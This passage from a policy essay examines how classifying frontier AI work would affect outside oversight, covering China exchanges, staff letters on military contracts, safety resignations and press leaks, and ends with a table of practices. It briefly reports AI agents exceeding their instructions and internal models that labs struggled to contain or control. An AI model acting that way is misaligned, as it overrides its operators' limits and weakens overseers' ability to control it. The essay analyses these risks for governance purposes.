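The restrictions have not stopped all exchange. Chinese and Western scientists met in Shanghai in July 2025 and issued a joint statement on keeping advanced AI under human control. Chinese companies also publish the weights of strong models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, so Americans can download them and study how they fail without needing permission to travel. That access would end if China classified its best models. Americans would lose more from that than the Chinese would lose if Claude were classified, because the Chinese have never had Claude's weights.

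The Cairo Review reports that a more formal dialogue on governing frontier models was under consideration when the two presidents met in Beijing in mid-May, mainly because of Mythos. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, has suggested an international body like the IAEA that might include China. The Cairo Review expects serious political obstacles. A month after the summit, Lutnick barred all foreign nationals, including citizens of allied countries, from Anthropic's best models, which probably made Chinese officials less hopeful about cooperation.

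### Letters about military work

AI staff have objected to military work for years, and once they clearly won. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Some resigned, and Google let the contract expire.

In February 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*. They asked their companies to join Anthropic in refusing to let the military use their models for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing without human oversight. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within a day of Anthropic's blacklisting. Altman said the agreement included similar limits. A few days later, after criticism from staff and customers, he promised clearer wording against the surveillance of Americans. Caitlin Kalinowski,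 OpenAI's head of robotics hardware, still resigned over the agreement.

More than 30 OpenAI and Google employees also supported Anthropic's lawsuit in a brief to the court. In April hundreds of people at Google asked its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified military work. Google was among the eight companies that agreed on 1 May to put their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks.

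The 2026 letters therefore changed some contract language at most. Google's employees had more leverage in 2018, when the Pentagon could not easily get the same work elsewhere. The Pentagon now has eight willing suppliers and can replace any one that gives in to its staff.

Still, the February letter depended on conditions that a classified programme would remove. Google's engineers knew what Anthropic had refused because both sides had argued about it in public. In a compartmented project, they might not have known that another supplier had objected, or what the customer wanted the model for. They could have complained to a manager but not organised with staff at the other company.

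### Resignations and private fears

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) describes a surge of public attention to the danger afterwards. Evan Hubinger, who has stayed at Anthropic as its head of alignment science, publicly gave a personal estimate of more than 10% for the risk of extinction within a decade, though he judged current models to be low-risk.

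Also in September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down, both companies promised embedded evaluators, and Cotra notes that both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. Cotra links the slower training to a run of incidents, starting in late August, in which AI agents exceeded their instructions. Coxon's resignation probably also made the companies' promises harder to postpone, but nobody can separate its effect from that of other causes.

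By early October David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left, calling the company's culture "broken". Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026) gives the company's reply that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to. No one has traced any particular change to Robinson. But he was the person best placed to compare the safety reports with what happened inside OpenAI, and his criticism gave readers a reason to doubt them.

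On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded employees to leave the frontier companies. If they all did, fewer people inside the projects would raise objections, and those who stayed would be the least worried. The harm would be greater in a classified project, because those who left could not tell the public what had worried them.

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. It said both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to contain or control them in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might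 slow down or hold models back. By early December it was too soon to know whether either company had done so.

The article also described a staff debate about keeping future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. If the companies kept their models internal anyway, customers and academics would lose access to the most dangerous ones even if no government classified them, and the embedded evaluators would be almost the only outsiders still able to examine them. A state takeover would then remove less outside scrutiny than one today, because the companies would already have ended much of it.

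A takeover would still make it riskier for employees to speak out. If the same facts had been classified, the people who spoke to Axios would have faced prison instead of dismissal or a lawsuit, and the article might never have appeared.

### Which practices could continue in secret

Giving six evaluators security clearances is manageable. METR's team already works on Anthropic's machines in Anthropic's offices, under rules about what it may repeat outside, and a government that wanted to keep such a team could clear its American members within a year. No government could clear every academic with a Claude subscription, and a secret letter could not do the job of a public one. The table lists what each practice needs to work as it does now, and the closest substitute that people with clearances could provide.

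| Practice | Needs uncleared people? | Needs foreign nationals? | Needs publication? | Does a cleared version exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | No, if the evaluators can get clearances | No, though some may be foreign | Yes, if the public is to benefit | Yes, in the nuclear weapons factories, where a cleared board publishes part of what it finds |
| Testing by customers and academics | Yes | Often | Usually | Only in part, through government red teams |
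| British testing of American models | No | Yes | No, since testers can report privately to the developer | Not known for AI, but the two countries share nuclear secrets |
| Joint tests by the network of institutes | Mostly | Yes | Mostly, so that others can copy the methods | Not for the whole network; possible among close allies |
| Exchange with Chinese researchers | Yes | Yes | Usually | No, although governments can pass on simple warnings |
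| Staff letters about military use | Usually | Often | Yes | A complaint inside the project, which the public never sees |
| Resignation with public reasons | No | No | Yes | A report to an inspector general or the intelligence committees |
| Anonymous accounts to journalists | Yes, since reporters and readers lack clearances | No | Yes | None |
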